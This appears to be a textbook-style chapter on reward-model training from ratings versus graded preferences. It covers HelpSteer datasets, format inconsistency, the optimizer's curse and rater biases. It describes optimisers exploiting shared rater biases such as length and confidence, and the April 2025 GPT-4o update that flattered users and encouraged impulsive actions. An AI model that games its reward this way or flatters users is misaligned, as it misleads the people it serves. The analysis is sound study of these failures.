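Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and graded preferences. Raters saw a prompt with two answers and graded each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged each pair.

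The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but mostly because this procedure removes disagreement.

The strength of preference correlated with the difference in helpfulness grades at 0.90. But raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness grade. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices capture finer distinctions than grades. Some of these preferences may come from the instructions, which told raters to pick the shorter answer if two were otherwise equal.

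The researchers then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench. They trained the rating models by minimising squared error and the choice models with variants of the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
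| Choices, with a margin for strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then ratings converted to weighted choices | 92.9 |
| Weighted choices, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

The best model trained on ratings alone and the best trained on choices alone were 0.3 points apart. With 2,985 test questions, a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point, so the two effectively tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses everything the raters recorded. The training conditions were not identical, because the rating models went through their data twice and the choice models only once, on a set that excluded pairs without a clear winner.

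### What the second format added

The combined method trains a model to predict helpfulness grades, then continues training it on choices weighted by strength of preference. This scored 0.7 points higher than training on ratings alone. Converting the grades to choices for the second stage added nothing, so the improvement came from the new judgements rather than the change of loss. Extrapolation added the last 0.4 points by taking the change in the network's weights between the two stages and extending it by a factor of 1.52.

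The second stage did not preserve the grading scale. The first stage learned to predict grades from 0 to 4, but the final model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A format-agnostic learner would keep fitting the grades while it learned from the choices. Wang and colleagues recommend using rating models to filter data by an absolute threshold and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning.

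Direct choices also worked better than converted ratings when the researchers trained a chatbot with DPO. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare a chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for length. The starting model scored 38.1 on this test. Training on direct choices raised the score to 40.4, while training on converted ratings lowered it to 32.6. On Arena-Hard, both lowered the score, from 55.7 to 52.8 with direct choices and to 47.7 with converted ratings. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward model scored much higher, at 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 85.0 on Arena-Hard.

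### Graded preferences in 2025 and 2026

The developers' next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used only graded preferences. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. The developers again weighted the Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of each preference. They no longer tested on RewardBench, where the best models scored above 95% and superficial differences in formatting could give away the right answer.

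Their best score on RM-Bench was 82.4%, from a model trained only on the multilingual comparisons. The best score on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was 73.7%, from a model trained only on the English comparisons. The same starting model trained on the older HelpSteer2 choices scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench. Training on all the comparisons gave 78.5% and 68.9%, lower than either specialised model on both tests.

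Degrees of preference may have meant different things in the English and multilingual data. Labels from the contractor for the English comparisons clustered around "better", while those from the multilingual contractor clustered around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. When the loss is weighted by strength, "better" counts twice as much as "slightly better", so a contractor's habits can change how much its data influence the model. Fitting separate boundaries for each contractor, using the approach of Afsharrad and colleagues, could correct for this.

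The researchers also trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score. These reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, and averaging 32 scores per answer raised the figures to 85.5% and 78.6%. A single critique and score takes more than 100 times as much computation as a score from a conventional reward model, so the method is computationally demanding for reinforcement learning.

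*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines choices with grades inside the model. For each answer, the network gives a probability p(s) to every grade s, and the probability that answer w beats answer l is

P(w over l) = Σ over s of p_w(s) · (probability that l's grade is below s)

With the three-step grades used earlier, A beats C with probability 0.26 × 0.62 + 0.56 × 0.85 = 0.64. Training on choices raises the winner's grade and lowers the loser's, but it does not tie the grades to any human standard. The researchers therefore added labels of good, normal or bad, which confine an answer's probability to the matching part of the scale.

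Adding the labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model. A small change is expected, because the benchmarks mainly test whether a model can tell which of several answers is better, and an absolute standard helps little with that.

### When ratings and choices contradict each other

Raters in HelpSteer2 graded two answers with both on screen, which probably made their grades and choices more consistent. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected grades and choices independently. People graded single answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, on a seven-point scale, and also compared pairs of those answers, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted the grades into choices and checked 500 pairs.

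| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The inconsistency of about 60% therefore comes mostly from pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. But even when both formats produced a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time. Overall, 40.6% of pairs matched, not much more than the 33% expected by chance if the two sets of answers were unrelated.

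Ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of this. The researchers compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that switching formats may cause no more disagreement than switching raters.

Some contradictions did reflect different standards. For one prompt, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people who graded each answer separately marked the denser one down heavily for not following the instructions.

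Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the feedback format used for training affects which model wins an evaluation. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5 because the human dataset was too small. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. People used both formats to judge the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate above that of a random Alpaca answer.

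| Reward model trained on | Evaluation by choices | Evaluation by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | +11.2 points | +4.3 points |
| Ratings | +5.3 points | +5.0 points |

Each evaluation format favoured the model trained on that format. The researchers call this evaluation inconsistency and found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 as the judge. But the rating model's lead under ratings is only 0.7 points, well within sampling error for 553 prompts. More clearly, the choice model's 5.9-point lead under choices disappeared when people rated the answers. This might be because people value different things when they rate answers, or because ratings produce more ties and so hide real differences. A developer who evaluates only in the training format could miss either problem.

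### More detailed feedback on images

A developer can ask raters about more qualities instead of using a finer scale. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 5,000 computer-generated images. Nine people had graded each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited its prompt and purpose. One reward model learned the average grade directly. The others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined these into an overall score.

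The direct model predicted people's grades for new images better than the detailed models did. It would also be cheaper to train if each attribute cost as much to collect as an overall grade. The researchers then had each type of model select images and asked participants which selection they preferred. The participants chose the direct model's image in 25.6% of cases and the detailed model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the other 49.5%.

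Other AI models, not people, labelled the attributes, so labelling errors could explain the result. The researchers may also have picked the wrong attributes. To test this, they replaced the human grades with an artificial rule that used three attributes: photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on these three did better than one trained only on the rule's output. Adding the other attributes helped little, and using only attributes outside the rule made performance much worse.

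Detailed feedback therefore helps when the developer knows what the overall judgement depends on, but a learned objective is often meant to discover this. Detailed feedback also takes longer to give. In the study's image comparisons, an overall judgement took 53 seconds on average, while judgements on eight separate attributes took 186 seconds in total.

### Why the best-looking item disappoints

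An optimiser picks items with unusually high scores, and an item can score high because it is good or because its estimate has a large error in its favour. Suppose true utilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error with the same distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the item with the highest estimate out of 100 has an estimated utility of about 3.5. Error accounts for half the variance in the estimates, so on average it also accounts for half of that 3.5, and the item's true utility is about 1.8.

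| Items searched | Estimated utility of the selected item | Its true utility | True utility of the best item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Searching through more items still finds better ones here, but the estimate increasingly overstates the selected item's value. A developer who knows the noise level can halve every estimate to get a fair forecast, but this doesn't change which item ranks first. Selecting a better item from the same set requires more accurate estimates. With four times as many independent answers, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.5, and the item selected from 100 has a true value of about 2.2.

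The same effect can inflate benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each reward model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so these models would probably score slightly lower on a new test.

Random mistakes by raters do limited damage if a network can learn from many similar examples. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their training labels with random ones, their model performed as well as before. Mistakes that many raters share do not average out, and an optimiser can exploit them. Suppose a short answer is 0.3 units better than a long one, but length adds 0.5 to the log-odds that raters choose the long one. Raters will choose the long answer 55% of the time, and the fitted utility will put it 0.2 ahead. The optimiser can then raise its score by lengthening other answers.

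### Which errors each format invites

Grades barely separate items above the top boundary, such as the summaries with utilities of 4 and 6 in the earlier examples. If an optimiser has 50 of each and one rater grades every summary once, the rater will grade about 45 of the weaker summaries and 49 of the stronger ones as good. Picking at random among those would find a stronger summary 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the optimiser ignored the grades. The problem appeared even with a chatbot as weak as Alpaca. Bansal and colleagues found that people gave many of its answers the maximum grade of 7.

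Pairwise choices still separate such answers, but they also reward anything that sways a quick comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Length can have a similar effect. The English reward model from *HelpSteer3-Preference* scored a correct, concise answer above an incorrect, concise one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer.

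Training on choices does not always make a model favour length. The multilingual model was trained on the same format with the same loss, and its accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. In Bansal and colleagues' data, preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length. The prompts, the raters and their instructions therefore matter as well as the format. Wang, Zeng and colleagues told raters judging code to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A model trained only on those comparisons scored 94.0% on RM-Bench questions where the better answer also had the more elaborate style, but 52.2% on questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

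A chatbot trained with a biased reward model can still score higher on tests. Reinforcement learning with the English reward model raised a chatbot's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. A language model judges the answers on Arena-Hard, and such judges can give longer answers higher scores, so these results don't measure how much of the improvement people would notice.

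A thumbs-up records approval when the user gives it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can approve of an encouraging answer long before finding out whether the advice was good. Users also more readily approve of answers that agree with them than of answers that correct them. Changing the loss, for example from KTO to BCO, does not remove this bias, because it is in the feedback itself.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

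In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

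A small example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 unit above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 units higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. At the original weight, another change that added 0.2 units to the flattering answer's total score would also put it ahead. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

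OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. In a small trial, it tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

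The incident supports the concern that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reward flattery, but it does not show that they alone caused the failure. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The incident also gives little reason to think that pairwise choices would have prevented the problem, since the user trial also measured side-by-side preferences, and people who enjoy flattery may reward it in either format.

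In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Newer ways of collecting user feedback can have the same weakness. WildReward, a 2026 reward model trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, infers satisfaction from the user's next message, which usually arrives before the user can know whether the advice worked. A developer could keep thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but ask for them a week later, when the user has had time to find out.
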